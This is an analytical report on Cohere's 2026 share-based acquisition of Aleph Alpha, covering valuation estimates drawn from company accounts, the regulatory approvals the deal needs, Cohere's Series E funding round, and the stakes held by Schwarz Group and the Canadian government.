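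Aleph Alpha's value before the deal is harder to establish, because the company never published one. The Next Web puts it at about €2.7 billion after the 2023 funding round, and Delfineo at roughly €500 million. The accounts support the lower figure. During 2025, subscribed capital rose by €405 and the capital reserve by €4,252,000. If investors paid both amounts for new shares, they paid about €4.25 million for 0.7% of the company, which puts the value of the whole at

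€4,252,405 × 57,977 / 405 ≈ €609 million

At that price, the €110 million of equity raised in 2023 would have bought about 18% of Aleph Alpha. Thomas Knüwer's source had put the stake at about 20%, so the 2025 investors may have paid the same price as in the earlier round. Either way, €2.7 billion looks far too high.

The estimate of €609 million (about $730 million) also helps to explain the share split. The table compares this figure and two other measures with the reported 10%.

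| Measure | Cohere | Aleph Alpha | Aleph Alpha's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the deal | $7 billion | About $730 million (estimate) | 9% |
| Revenue for 2025 | $240 million (recurring) | About $50 million (booked) | 17% |
| Staff in April 2026 | More than 500 | About 200 | Under 30% |

osna.fm's *Aleph Alpha Joins Cohere to Challenge US Tech Giants* cites reports that the split was meant to match the two companies' revenues. The 2025 figures don't support this, since Cohere would have needed about $450 million in revenue for a nine-to-one ratio. The negotiators may have used forecasts, which would have favoured Cohere because it was growing faster. But the companies' earlier valuations give almost the reported split without any forecast.

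### Why a share exchange is weak evidence of value

A share exchange sets how two groups of owners divide a company without establishing what the company is worth. Aleph Alpha's 10% is worth $770 million if the combined company is worth $7.7 billion, roughly the sum of the two earlier valuations, and $2 billion if the combined company is worth $20 billion. The owners exchange the same shares in both cases.

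Paying $2 billion in cash would have left Cohere with less money for chips or staff, and given it a strong reason to check that Aleph Alpha was worth the price. When a company pays in its own shares, a generous valuation costs neither side anything as long as it is equally generous to both. A high valuation could even help Cohere, which was about to raise money. BetaKit reports that Gomez had also said in October 2025 that the company could go public "soon".

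The $20 billion figure may still have had some basis, since Aleph Alpha's owners were giving up their company and had good reason to examine Cohere's prospects. It may also reflect the price Cohere was discussing with investors for the coming round, but nobody had paid that price in April. It is unclear whether the figure included the new money. The round's first close in October is better evidence because it involved new investment. Sacra put the prospective valuation at 35.7 billion Canadian dollars, though Cohere didn't disclose how much money came in.

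### Merger or acquisition

Mukherjee and Ersen report that Chadwick told Reuters Cohere was "bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere" and would "merge the two entities". On the same day, Gomez called the deal a "merger" when speaking to journalists in Berlin. The descriptions are compatible because a company can take over another and then combine the two into one organisation.

Nearly all the known terms point to an acquisition. Cohere's shareholders get about 90% of the combined company, which keeps Cohere's name and chief executive. Heise concluded that the Canadians would clearly be in control. Reuters wrote that Cohere had agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, and Tech.eu titled its article *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere*.

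The most accurate short description of the deal is "an acquisition paid for in shares". The best argument for calling it a merger is that Aleph Alpha's owners remain shareholders and take part in the combined company's gains and losses. But that is because they are paid in shares, and it gives them little control. With 10% of the votes, they could not normally block a decision on their own unless they had negotiated special protections.

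The label was sensitive in Germany because politicians and newspapers had presented Aleph Alpha as the country's answer to OpenAI. Calling the deal a merger let the government present it as a success, whereas "takeover" suggested that this hope had failed. Wildberger spoke of a "global AI champion" and joked that the company had "German-Canadian citizenship", according to heise. MLex's *Cohere-Aleph Alpha merger ‘strong signal for Germany as an AI hub’* (2026) quotes the minister calling the deal a strong signal for the country.

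*Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, in the investor's newsletter hightechinvesting, argued that much of the German press had adopted the language of the official release, and that no official statement had mentioned the 90/10 split. The Next Web wrote that both governments needed the word "merger" for political reasons. This is more convincing for Germany than for Canada, where the concern was that Cohere might leave. Canadians had no reason to object if their company was the buyer. Earlier in April, Joelle Pineau had promised that Cohere would always have its headquarters in Canada, and Hemmadi reports that the company said it would remain Canadian-owned.

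In June 2025, Gomez said that Cohere was "not for sale" and that "acquisition is failure", because it would end the building of the company. In April 2026, many German critics took the same view of Aleph Alpha's deal with Cohere.

### What Cohere gains

Cohere wanted customers in Germany, especially in the public sector. The Decoder reports that a source familiar with the plans told the press that Aleph Alpha's contracts with the digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg were a major attraction. The value of these contracts is uncertain, since Baden-Württemberg had continued F13 without Aleph Alpha.

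The contacts may be worth more than the existing contracts. A public authority choosing a supplier for confidential files will want one that has references from similar authorities and staff who know German administrative law. Cohere would have needed years to build this alone. Aleph Alpha also had industrial clients, including Bosch, SAP and Deutsche Bank, according to BNN Bloomberg. SAP was already a Cohere partner and an Aleph Alpha investor, so the two customer lists overlapped.

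Aleph Alpha's experience with European languages, which Gomez hoped to gain, includes research on tokenizers that could make Cohere's models cheaper to run in German. Gomez told AFP in June that Europe was already Cohere's second-largest region by revenue, and heise noted that the EU was preparing a law that could set criteria for companies supplying AI to public authorities. A company with staff and research in Germany might meet such criteria more easily.

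The products are a less convincing reason for the merger. Patience argues that Cohere's models and Aleph Alpha's PhariaAI make a more complete system together. But PhariaAI overlaps with Cohere's North, since both run on customers' own premises and work with other companies' models. The combined company may end up maintaining two similar platforms or asking some customers to switch. Patience also raises this risk, asking whether one platform will absorb the other.

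The companies are a better match in how they sell their products. In May 2025 about 85% of Cohere's business came from private deployments, according to a Reuters report cited by hightechinvesting. Such deployments require local engineers, and Aleph Alpha had about 200 employees, many with experience of this work in Germany.

### What Aleph Alpha gains

Aleph Alpha needed scale. Its revenue grew by about a third in 2025, but staff costs more than doubled, from €13.0 million to €32.0 million, and its annual loss rose from €2.1 million to €34.1 million. Cohere, whose recurring revenue was almost five times Aleph Alpha's annual revenue, could spread the cost of research over a much larger business.

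Aleph Alpha still had €67.8 million in the bank at the end of 2025, €25 million less than a year earlier. Judging by the accounts, shareholders put in about €4 million during the year, so the business used roughly €29 million. At that rate the cash would have lasted a little over two years, and the job cuts of early 2026 would have stretched it further. The company could have kept selling software during that time, but it could not have afforded to train large models regularly.

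Aleph Alpha's owners had their own reasons to merge. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, particularly if it is losing money and hasn't attracted outside investors for more than two years. Cohere shares would be easier to sell if the company went public, though Gomez's target of making a profit by 2029 suggests that the owners might have to wait. At a $20 billion valuation, they would also have made a large paper profit relative to the €609 million estimate.

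Schwarz Group owned more than 20% of Aleph Alpha, and Reto Spörri, one of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives, had previously run Lidl's online business. The group was also about to invest €500 million in Cohere and host Cohere's models on its cloud service, STACKIT. A higher valuation of Cohere would have made Schwarz's existing stake look more valuable but its new investment more expensive. STACKIT would benefit from the deal at any valuation, as long as the combined company brought it customers.

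### Whether Germany lost its AI company

Critics in Germany saw the deal as the end of an attempt to build an independent national supplier. hightechinvesting calls it a "fire sale of the original ambition" and a bailout, and notes that Schwarz was investing its new money in Cohere instead of Aleph Alpha. The Decoder writes that the takeover exposes Europe's dependence on foreign AI, and blames governments for ignoring calls for a European alternative to GPT-3 until other companies had divided up the market.

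"Bailout" overstates Aleph Alpha's financial trouble, and "fire sale" is hard to reconcile with the share split. If the estimate from the accounts is right, Aleph Alpha's owners received roughly the share of the combined company that the last known valuations justified. Aleph Alpha had also stopped trying to compete with the leading developers in 2024, long before Cohere's offer, so the April deal didn't end that effort.

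The criticism is stronger when it concerns control. After the deal, managers in Toronto can decide which German research to continue and which public customers to serve, decisions an independent Aleph Alpha could have made for itself. They may have good commercial reasons to move work elsewhere. Despite Gomez's promise of more staff, the April release contained no binding commitment on jobs or research in Germany.

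Gomez answered the wider criticism in June, at the Vivatech trade fair in Paris. Anthropic had just withdrawn access to its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, after a White House order to keep them out of foreign hands, AFP reports. European politicians had warned about this dependence, and it was now a practical problem. Gomez said that models take enormous resources to build and that "each country can't build its own model", so he argued that democracies should build up several champions together.

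The financial side of this argument is sound. Aleph Alpha's entire 2025 revenue would have paid for less than half of a training run on the scale of GPT-4. The merger gives its researchers a better chance of working on large models, and German customers a better chance of finding a supplier outside the United States and China that will still exist in five years.

But in the same interview Gomez said that real sovereignty required "a company and champion within your nation". By that standard, the merger leaves Germany worse off unless Cohere's German business counts as a German champion, which depends on how much authority and research it keeps.

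The 10% share of the combined company belongs to Aleph Alpha's shareholders, who include the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The German state received nothing from the exchange. Any gain for German customers depends on the products and the terms of their contracts. In April, the German government had political assurances and intended to buy from the combined company, but no legal right to influence it had been announced.

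## The September 2026 agreement and the approvals it needs

In late August 2026, *Bericht* (2026), a short German news item, reported that the merger would soon be final, citing the specialist news service Tagesspiegel Background. Its headline used the word *Abschluss*, which can mean either signing a contract or completing a deal. The signing came first, and on 16 September Aidan Gomez announced at the ALL IN conference in Montréal that Cohere and Aleph Alpha had agreed on terms.

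Germany was the conference's Country of the Year, as the Government of Canada had announced in February. Gomez promised "a Canadian-German champion at the frontier on the world stage", Riehl reports. Samuel Weinbach, Aleph Alpha's co-founder, was also on stage. Asked whether the combined company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic, he said yes, adding, "That's why we're joining forces." This was optimistic, since Cohere's newest Command model was roughly level with one of Anthropic's smaller models.

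### What the contract adds to the April plan

Schwarz Digits' April release, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*, described a "planned deal", and either company could probably still have walked away from it. Cohere calls the September contract a "definitive business combination agreement". Such a contract usually obliges both sides to complete the deal once certain conditions are met, and a company that backs out simply because it has changed its mind can be taken to court. The contract also often sets a date after which either side may withdraw, and limits what the target company can do in the meantime, such as issuing new shares.

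The two companies stay separate until closing, the day the shares change hands. Aleph Alpha could therefore release Kolibri under its own name in October without contradicting the agreement.

The contract binds the companies but normally gives their customers no rights. In April, Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Reuters that the company would "commit to working with European infrastructure" (Mukherjee and Ersen, 2026). A German authority can rely on this commitment only if its own contract includes it or the state has separate rights. Cohere also promised "unique governance safeguards" in the subheading of its September press release (Cohere, 2026).

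The reported terms suggest that the deal is probably a share exchange rather than a merger in the strict legal sense. German law lets a private limited company (GmbH) merge across borders only with companies from the European Economic Area, so Aleph Alpha can't dissolve directly into a Canadian corporation. After a share exchange, it would survive as a German subsidiary, at least at first and perhaps under a new name. Public authorities' existing contracts would stay with that subsidiary, which would have a new owner.

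### The published terms

Deutscher reports that the combined company will use the Cohere brand once regulators clear the deal. Its headquarters will be in Toronto and Berlin, and Aleph Alpha's head office in Heidelberg will become a research centre. Berlin brings the company closer to the federal ministries it wants as customers. In its announcement of the move, Cohere did not give the number of jobs in Heidelberg.

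Cohere says the deal will increase its staff to more than 1,000. In April it had more than 500 employees and Aleph Alpha had about 200. If Aleph Alpha is still the same size, either Cohere has grown to about 800 in five months, through hiring or other acquisitions, or the total includes people it still plans to hire. The total therefore can't be used to estimate how many people will work in Germany.

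Gomez remains chief executive. Two of Aleph Alpha's leaders are to join the top management when the deal closes:

- Ilhan Scheer, co-chief executive of Aleph Alpha, becomes chief operating officer, responsible for how the company works internationally and how it grows. Scheer earlier founded fable+, a data analytics and transformation company.
- Samuel Weinbach, now co-chief research officer of Aleph Alpha, becomes chief research officer.

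These are important jobs for the smaller company to receive, given that its owners reportedly get only about 10% of the shares. Weinbach will have some say over which German research continues. But Cohere already has a chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, and it is unclear how she and Weinbach will divide the work. Reto Spörri, Aleph Alpha's other chief executive, was not given either job.

The companies have not published the contract or the price, so Riehl and Deutscher both rely on the reported $20 billion valuation. The share classes are unknown too, and they could matter as much as the 90/10 split. Start-ups often give investors preferred shares, which pay out first if the company is sold, and some give founders shares with extra votes. Aleph Alpha's owners could therefore hold 10% of the shares but have less than 10% of the votes, or receive less than 10% of the money in a sale.

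The companies have also not said where the parent company will be registered. A company can have two headquarters, because the term has no fixed legal meaning, but it normally has only one place of registration. That place determines which country's law governs the board and shareholders' rights. If Cohere Inc. remains the parent, as seems likely, Canadian law will apply.

It is also unclear what will happen to the research that the Dieter Schwarz Foundation pays for. In 2024 the research belonged to a separate company, and Aleph Alpha had an exclusive licence to sell the results. If Aleph Alpha survives as a subsidiary, it would normally keep that licence, unless the terms let that company cancel after a change of owner.

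### "The first transatlantic sovereign AI solution"

This phrase comes from the headline of the press release, which is datelined Toronto and Heidelberg but lists only Cohere (2026) as its author. On its website, Cohere writes slightly more carefully that the combined company will "effectively create" such a solution. ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* attributes a similar claim to the companies, but with "firm" instead of "solution".

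The claim about a firm is easier to defend than the claim about a solution. After closing, Cohere will have headquarters, research centres and senior managers on both sides of the Atlantic. A solution is something a customer can buy, and at signing the two companies still had separate products. A joint product might be, for example, Cohere's North running Aleph Alpha's German models on STACKIT, with one contract and one support team. It would be sovereign only if the customer controlled the data and could keep the system running after a dispute with the supplier.

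The claim to be "first" depends on what counts as sovereign. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for German public bodies that was to run on the cloud of an SAP subsidiary. That offer is also transatlantic, and SAP advertised it as sovereign too. Cohere can reply that an American supplier remains subject to American courts. But excluding American suppliers removes nearly all the possible competitors on the western side of the Atlantic, which makes being first a much smaller achievement.

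### Which approvals the deal needs

Cohere said in September that the transaction was still subject to "final regulatory approvals". The wording suggests it already had some, but Cohere did not say which. The table shows which approvals the law appears to require, based on the companies' published figures.

| Approval | Who decides | Does the deal need it? | Known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' consent | Aleph Alpha's owners | Yes | Probably given by September |
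| German merger control | Bundeskartellamt, the federal competition authority | Probably not | No known filing or clearance |
| German investment screening | Federal economics ministry | Very likely | No known filing or clearance |
| EU merger and subsidy control | European Commission | Almost certainly not | No known filing |
| Canadian competition and investment review | Canadian authorities | Probably not for the purchase itself | No known filing |

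In April, The Decoder reported that Aleph Alpha's shareholders and the regulators still had to approve the merger. By September, Cohere mentioned only the regulators, so the shareholders had probably agreed. In a GmbH, each owner has to transfer their shares in a notarised contract. Start-ups often have an agreement that lets a large majority force the remaining owners to sell.

**German merger control** is about competition. If a merger falls under the rules, the companies may carry it out only after clearance, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Merger control*. The rules begin at section 35 of the German Competition Act, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Under the thresholds in force since 2021, the companies must together have annual turnover of more than €500 million worldwide, and one must have more than €50 million in Germany and another more than €17.5 million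 there.

At the exchange rate in Deutscher's article, Cohere's reported $240 million for 2025 is about €209 million. Aleph Alpha's accounts show €41.5 million for the same year:

€209 million + €41.5 million ≈ €251 million

This is half the worldwide threshold. Cohere's figure is recurring revenue, which may differ from its booked turnover, but turnover would have to be more than double that figure to change the result.

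Germany also has a threshold based on the size of the transaction, but it probably doesn't apply either, because it still requires €500 million in combined worldwide turnover. It is meant for purchases of companies with low sales and a high price, a description that seems to fit Aleph Alpha. Under this rule, a price above €400 million can make up for the target's low turnover in Germany. Aleph Alpha's owners would receive roughly $2 billion in shares at the reported valuation, far more than that minimum.

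Schwarz Group's large retail sales could change the calculation if the company gained enough influence over Cohere. German law treats buying 25% of a company as a merger, and sometimes also buying a smaller stake that brings comparable influence. Schwarz owned more than 20% of Aleph Alpha, which would become a little over 2% of the combined company. Its planned investment of €500 million would add less than 3% at the $20 billion valuation. The resulting stake of about 5% should not count as a merger unless Schwarz has negotiated unusually strong rights.

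If the Bundeskartellamt did review the deal, it would have one month to decide whether to open an in-depth investigation. Cohere's North and Aleph Alpha's PhariaAI compete, but both companies are small next to their American rivals, so there would be little reason for one. In-depth investigations can take much longer, and Rosenfeld and Steinbarth (2026) describe two examples in *Merger Control 2026*. In one, the authority took 7.8 months to prohibit the meat producer Tönnies from taking over slaughterhouses from its competitor Vion. In the other, which began in 2025, it took 7.4 months to allow the construction company Strabag to take over its competitor Stumpp, on condition that Stumpp sell an asphalt-mixing plant. An investigation of that length, starting in September 2026, would last until spring 2027.

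German investment screening is probably the most important approval, because it has no turnover threshold and Cohere comes from outside the EU. The economics ministry can examine any purchase by a non-EU investor of at least 25% of a German company's votes, and Cohere is buying all of Aleph Alpha's. The ministry assesses whether the purchase is likely to harm public order or security. It can clear the deal, impose conditions or prohibit it, though a prohibition needs the consent of the whole federal government.

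For some technologies, the buyer must notify the ministry and wait for clearance before closing. The list in the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance has included certain AI products since 2021, with a lower threshold of 20% of the votes. It covers only AI products that can improve their own algorithms and can be used for purposes such as automated cyberattacks, surveillance, or imitating people to spread disinformation.

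Lawyers could argue whether this describes Aleph Alpha's models. A language model can imitate people, but its weights normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't improve itself in use. The government wrote this list before ChatGPT was released, and it fits chatbots poorly. A cautious buyer would probably notify the ministry anyway, or apply for a certificate of non-objection, because the ministry can otherwise open a review up to five years after the contract.

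Aleph Alpha's work for the German military could also raise the question of whether a stricter procedure applies. That procedure covers any foreign buyer of a company that makes weapons or security products for classified government data. Selling language models to the military doesn't automatically put a company in that group.

Political support makes a prohibition very unlikely. Tech.eu reported in April that both governments had endorsed the deal, and Germany's digital ministry had been its main advocate within the government. The economics ministry must still clear the deal, however, and can ask for commitments in return. It could seek promises to keep research and jobs in Germany, although it is not known whether it asked for any commitments.

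**The EU and Canada.** Aleph Alpha is much too small for the merger to fall under EU merger control. Even the lower of the two sets of thresholds requires at least two of the companies to have €100 million or more each in EU turnover. The EU also reviews purchases by companies with foreign subsidies, but requires a notification only if the foreign support exceeds €50 million and the target has EU turnover of at least €500 million. Ottawa's award to Cohere of up to C$240 million (about €150 million) is well above the first threshold, but Aleph Alpha's total turnover is about a twelfth of the second. The Commission could still request a notification if it suspected that a subsidy was distorting the purchase. Germany makes the investment screening decision, though the Commission and other member states can comment.

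Canada's investment law covers foreign investment in Canadian companies, so it doesn't apply to Cohere's purchase of a German one. It could apply to the Cohere shares that Aleph Alpha's owners receive in exchange, because the government may review even small foreign stakes on national security grounds. Canadian merger control depends largely on the target's assets and sales in Canada, and Aleph Alpha has no known significant business there.

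### Whether the deal has closed

The companies planned to close in 2026. Under German investment screening, the ministry has two months after learning of a contract to decide whether to open an in-depth review. If it learned of this contract on the day of the signing, that period ended on 16 November. Cohere listed Aleph Alpha among its completed transactions on 13 November, which is consistent with clearance in the first stage. An in-depth review could take another four months from the day the ministry had all the documents, and longer in difficult cases, which would push the closing into 2027.

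The ministry doesn't normally announce its decisions in individual cases, so the lack of a public clearance is weak evidence that the deal hasn't closed. The dpa report of 26 November, *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, mentions a finance ministry approval, but that approval concerned the government's planned one-euro stake and would not have cleared the purchase of Aleph Alpha.

When shares in a GmbH change hands, the notary has to file a new list of shareholders with the German commercial register, where anyone can read it. If Aleph Alpha's list names Cohere or one of its subsidiaries as the owner, the deal has closed.

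## The October 2026 funding round, Schwarz Group and Canada's investment

On 29 October 2026, six weeks after signing the agreement with Aleph Alpha, Cohere announced the first close of its Series E funding round. At a first close, the investors who are ready sign, and the company can then bring in others, usually on the same terms. Cohere is aiming to raise up to C$7 billion in the round (Cohere, 2026).

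Schwarz Group companies lead the round. *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026) lists three new investors: the Government of Canada, Bullhound Capital, and Bell Ventures, which belongs to the Canadian telecoms company Bell. Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, had invested before.

Cohere calls the round the largest private financing ever raised by a Canadian technology company. That claim describes the C$7 billion target, as Cohere declined to say how much investors had committed. Its finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg only that the first close included "most of it". If he meant most of the C$7 billion, investors had committed more than C$3.5 billion. Two contributions are public: up to C$1.6 billion from Canada and €500 million (between C$750 million and C$800 million) from Schwarz Group.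 Other investors would then have committed more than C$1 billion, and possibly much more, since Canada will pay in stages and Cohere may not have counted Canada's full amount.

*Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere*, a dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, overstates the round's progress by describing it as completed. Schwarz Group is the lead investor in the sense that it committed first, in April, before the other investors had agreed on terms. Canada may invest about twice as much.

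### One valuation in two currencies

Cohere gives its valuation as C$35.7 billion, while Bloomberg puts it at $20.5 billion in US currency. The two figures describe the same share price. Cohere's is a post-money valuation, which includes the new investment, and Bloomberg's is a pre-money valuation, which leaves it out:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

Chang (2026), in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, converts Canada's C$1.6 billion into about US$1.14 billion, so one Canadian dollar was worth about 71 US cents. At that rate the figures fit together:

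| | Canadian dollars | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere before the round | 28.7 billion | 20.5 billion |
| New money, if the round reaches its target | 7.0 billion | 5.0 billion |
| Cohere after the round | 35.7 billion | 25.4 billion |

The C$35.7 billion post-money valuation therefore depends on Cohere raising the full C$7 billion. If it raises only C$5 billion at the same share price, the valuation will be C$33.7 billion. Cohere's value had hardly changed in the six months since April, when it was reported as $20 billion. Nearly all of the difference between the two figures comes from using Canadian dollars and including the new money.

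In September, the Globe and Mail reported that Cohere was in talks to raise $2 billion to $3 billion at a valuation of $20 billion, according to BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026). By late October, the target was up to $5 billion at almost the same valuation. The April valuation was probably the one Cohere was already discussing with investors.

Investors have now committed money at that price, but most of the named ones have other interests in Cohere. A high valuation increases the paper value of the shares that Inovia, Nvidia and Prosperity7 already own, and of the Cohere shares that Schwarz Group receives for its stake in Aleph Alpha. Nvidia designs the chips that Cohere needs, Bell is a customer, and the Canadian government wants a national champion. Bullhound Capital is the only named investor without another obvious connection. The price may still be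 right, since all of them can lose money, but investors with no ties to the company might have bargained harder.

### Is Aleph Alpha part of the $20.5 billion?

Neither Cohere nor Bloomberg has said whether the pre-money valuation counts the shares that Aleph Alpha's owners are to receive. Whether those shares are counted changes the total by about a tenth, if the reported 90/10 split is right.

If the valuation counts those shares, the stake held by Aleph Alpha's former owners was worth about $2 billion before the round. If the round raises its full amount, the shares sold in it would make up about 20% of the company. Aleph Alpha's former owners would then hold about 8% and Cohere's earlier shareholders about 72%.

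If the $20.5 billion covers only Cohere, it represents 90% of the combined company's value before the round. Aleph Alpha's 10% would add about $2.3 billion, and the combined company would be worth about $28 billion (C$39 billion) after a full round.

The first reading is more likely. The price is almost the same as the one reported for the two companies together in April, when BetaKit described the planned Series E as an investment in the combined company. Investors also normally count shares that a company has promised to issue, because those shares will dilute their own, and by October Cohere had signed a contract to issue shares for Aleph Alpha.

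On the other hand, BetaKit still described the purchase of Aleph Alpha as being in its "final steps" on the day of the first close. Bloomberg wrote that Cohere's value had roughly tripled in a year. Its earlier report, *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025), gave a valuation of about $7 billion for Cohere alone. If Aleph Alpha accounts for a tenth of the new value, Cohere's own value rose about 2.6-fold instead of 2.9-fold, but a journalist could round either figure to three.

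### Schwarz Group's roles

Schwarz Group's stake of more than 20% in Aleph Alpha becomes about 1.7% of the combined company after a full funding round. If the €500 million bought ordinary shares at the October price, it would add about 2%, bringing Schwarz's stake to about 4%. The combined company also depends on Schwarz in several other ways.

Schwarz Digits described the €500 million as "structured financing", so the terms probably go beyond a plain purchase of shares. Schwarz might be lending money that it can later convert into shares, paying in stages, or buying shares with a guaranteed minimum return. By contrast, Cohere's August 2025 round was entirely equity and paid only for new shares, so the money went to the company and not to selling shareholders, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation*.

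The published terms give no further detail. Suppose Schwarz has lent Cohere $600 million, roughly the value of its commitment, and can convert the loan into 2.4% of the company. If Cohere doubles in value, Schwarz can convert the loan into shares worth $1.2 billion. If someone buys Cohere for only $5 billion, an ordinary 2.4% stake brings in $120 million, but a lender gets the full $600 million back before shareholders get anything. An investor with this protection can accept a high valuation at little risk, so the C$35.7 billion valuation would overstate what an ordinary share is worth.

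Schwarz also owns STACKIT, which began as the retailer's internal computing platform and now sells cloud services to outside customers. The April release called STACKIT the "technical backbone" of the alliance with Cohere. In October, Christian Müller, co-head of Schwarz Digits, said the aim was to integrate Cohere's models directly into STACKIT.

The group is also building a large data centre in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin. In November 2025 it announced that it would spend €11 billion on the site, which would have room for up to 100,000 graphics processors. It expected to finish the first stage by the end of 2027. Aleph Alpha used 768 processors to train Kolibri, so even a few such projects would use only a small part of that capacity. Schwarz needs large tenants, and Cohere is an obvious candidate because it trains language models and also runs them for other customers. Neither side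 has announced that Cohere will rent space there.

Finally, Schwarz is a possible customer for the software. In 2023, Aleph Alpha's investors promised €60 million in orders, though it is unclear how much of this came from Schwarz. A retailer with thousands of shops has many uses for workplace software such as Cohere's North.

### How the money could return to Schwarz

Part of the €500 million could come back to Schwarz as cloud fees, because Cohere rents processors from STACKIT, which Schwarz owns, to train models or run them for customers. Schwarz could also earn money indirectly when a German authority pays for a Cohere model on STACKIT, since STACKIT keeps the part of the price that covers hosting.

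Only part of the fees is profit. If Cohere spends €200 million on STACKIT over several years and STACKIT's costs for chips, electricity and staff are €150 million, Schwarz earns €50 million, which in effect reduces the cost of its €500 million investment to €450 million. Schwarz can also report €200 million in cloud sales, which makes STACKIT look more successful to other customers, even though Schwarz supplied the money.

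Cohere records these fees as a cost, so they don't inflate its revenue. Orders from Schwarz for Cohere's software would inflate it, because the buyer would have just given Cohere money. A customer may have good reasons to buy from a company it has invested in, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have bought the same product from anyone else.

The main risk for Cohere is that it overpays for computing or chooses STACKIT when another cloud would suit it better. The other shareholders, including the Canadian government, would bear most of the cost, while Schwarz would collect the fees. The April release promised an alternative to dependence on any single vendor or infrastructure, but that is hard to offer with a single technical backbone. Customers would have less reason to trust the promise if new features reached STACKIT first or worked properly only there.

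Cohere still benefits substantially. It gets a German cloud operator that public authorities already use, and probably a partner in large tenders. It also gets money from a family-controlled business that, unlike many venture funds, doesn't have to sell its shares by a certain date. OpenAI and Anthropic grew on similar terms, while Aleph Alpha avoided such terms under Jonas Andrulis and struggled to pay for large models.

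The arrangement is therefore probably worth the risk for Cohere as long as it can buy computing elsewhere and its customers can choose another cloud, as they can now. A promise to spend a minimum amount on STACKIT would be a warning sign, particularly at a fixed price, since computing prices tend to fall. Cohere and Schwarz have not said whether such a promise exists.

### What Canada agreed to

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced Canada's investment at the AI research institute Mila in Montréal, on the first day of a Canada-EU summit. Canada committed to an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion, according to *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Ottawa will pay in stages and receive regular reports on whether Cohere is keeping its promises.

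This investment is nearly seven times as large as the C$240 million award of 2024 and, unlike that award, gives Ottawa shares. If Canada pays the full amount at the October price and the round is filled, it will own about 4.5% of Cohere. Federal institutions already owned some shares indirectly. Bloomberg's 2025 report names the Business Development Bank of Canada, which the federal government owns, and the Public Sector Pension Investment Board, which invests pension money for federal employees.

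In return, Cohere made five commitments:

| Commitment | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 new, well-paid technical jobs in Canada | 2030 | How long the jobs must last |
| At least C$1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in Canada | 2030 | Who will own and operate it |
| Canadian incorporation and headquarters | None given | How long the promise lasts |
| Research partnerships, and opportunities for students and graduates | None given | How much Cohere must spend |
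| Continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | None given | What the work involves |

Under the promise on incorporation, Cohere's parent company will stay incorporated under Canadian law, even with a second headquarters in Berlin. The September agreement had left this open.

The computing commitment, about US$1.2 billion, is slightly larger than Canada's whole investment. Ottawa is therefore buying shares in a company that will spend roughly the same amount on data centres in Canada, using Ottawa's money or other investors'. Much of that spending will go abroad for chips, and more will if a foreign company runs the site, as CoreWeave does in Cambridge, Ontario. The published commitment doesn't require a Canadian operator, although opposition MPs had criticised the 2024 award for the same omission.

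In April an unnamed source told BetaKit that intellectual property would remain in Canada after the merger, but the government's announcement doesn't promise this. A Canadian headquarters doesn't guarantee it, because a company can transfer patents and model weights to a foreign subsidiary or license them to a foreign partner. The omission may be deliberate, since Aleph Alpha's researchers will keep producing new work in Heidelberg and Germany would have reason to object if all of it had to belong to a Canadian company. Ottawa's unpublished contract may also include a clause on intellectual property.

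The government has not said whether its shares come with a seat on the board, a veto over certain decisions, or only the rights of an ordinary shareholder. BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026) reports that venture capital investors were still asking which milestones Cohere had to meet and how much control Ottawa had. It is also unclear whether Canada will pay the October price at every stage. At a fixed price, Canada would pay less than the shares are worth if Cohere's value rises, but more if the value falls and the contract still obliges Canada to buy.

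Without special rights, Canada can't block Cohere's decisions with 4.5% of the votes. Ottawa's influence would come mainly from its power to withhold the next payment, which it would lose once it made the last one. This matters most for the headquarters, which Cohere could move in the 2030s, after it has received all the money. Canada can already review a foreign takeover of Cohere under its investment law, but that law does little to stop a company from gradually hiring more of its staff abroad.

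### Should Canada own part of Cohere?

According to BetaKit, this is probably the largest equity investment the federal government has ever made in a single private technology company. It is three times the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which the government set up to buy stakes in small and medium-sized companies.

Ministers gave several reasons for Canada's investment. François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, argued in Ottawa on 2 November that scale matters in strategic industries and that other countries also support their AI companies. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (2026) reports that Champagne expects the state to play a larger part in building such companies. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, wants to give companies reasons to stay in Canada. Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, cites the AI chip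 companies Taalas and Tenstorrent as examples of the kind of loss the government hopes to prevent.

Equity has an advantage over a grant because the public shares in the profit if the company succeeds. If Cohere's value doubles, Canada's stake will be worth C$3.2 billion, whereas the 2024 award can at best return what Ottawa paid. But if Cohere's value falls back to the $7 billion of September 2025, or about C$10 billion, the stake will be worth about C$450 million, a loss of more than C$1.1 billion.

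Carney said that the government was investing on a "commercial basis" alongside private investors. If Canada pays the same price for the same kind of shares, the private investors provide a check on that price, though nobody outside the deal can verify that the terms are similar. A commercial basis also matters legally, because the EU's rules on foreign subsidies generally don't treat state money invested on market terms as a subsidy. But a purely commercial investor wouldn't ask a company to create jobs in a particular country. Canada's conditions may raise Cohere's costs, for example if computing is cheaper elsewhere, and all its shareholders would then pay for a benefit that mainly goes to Canada.

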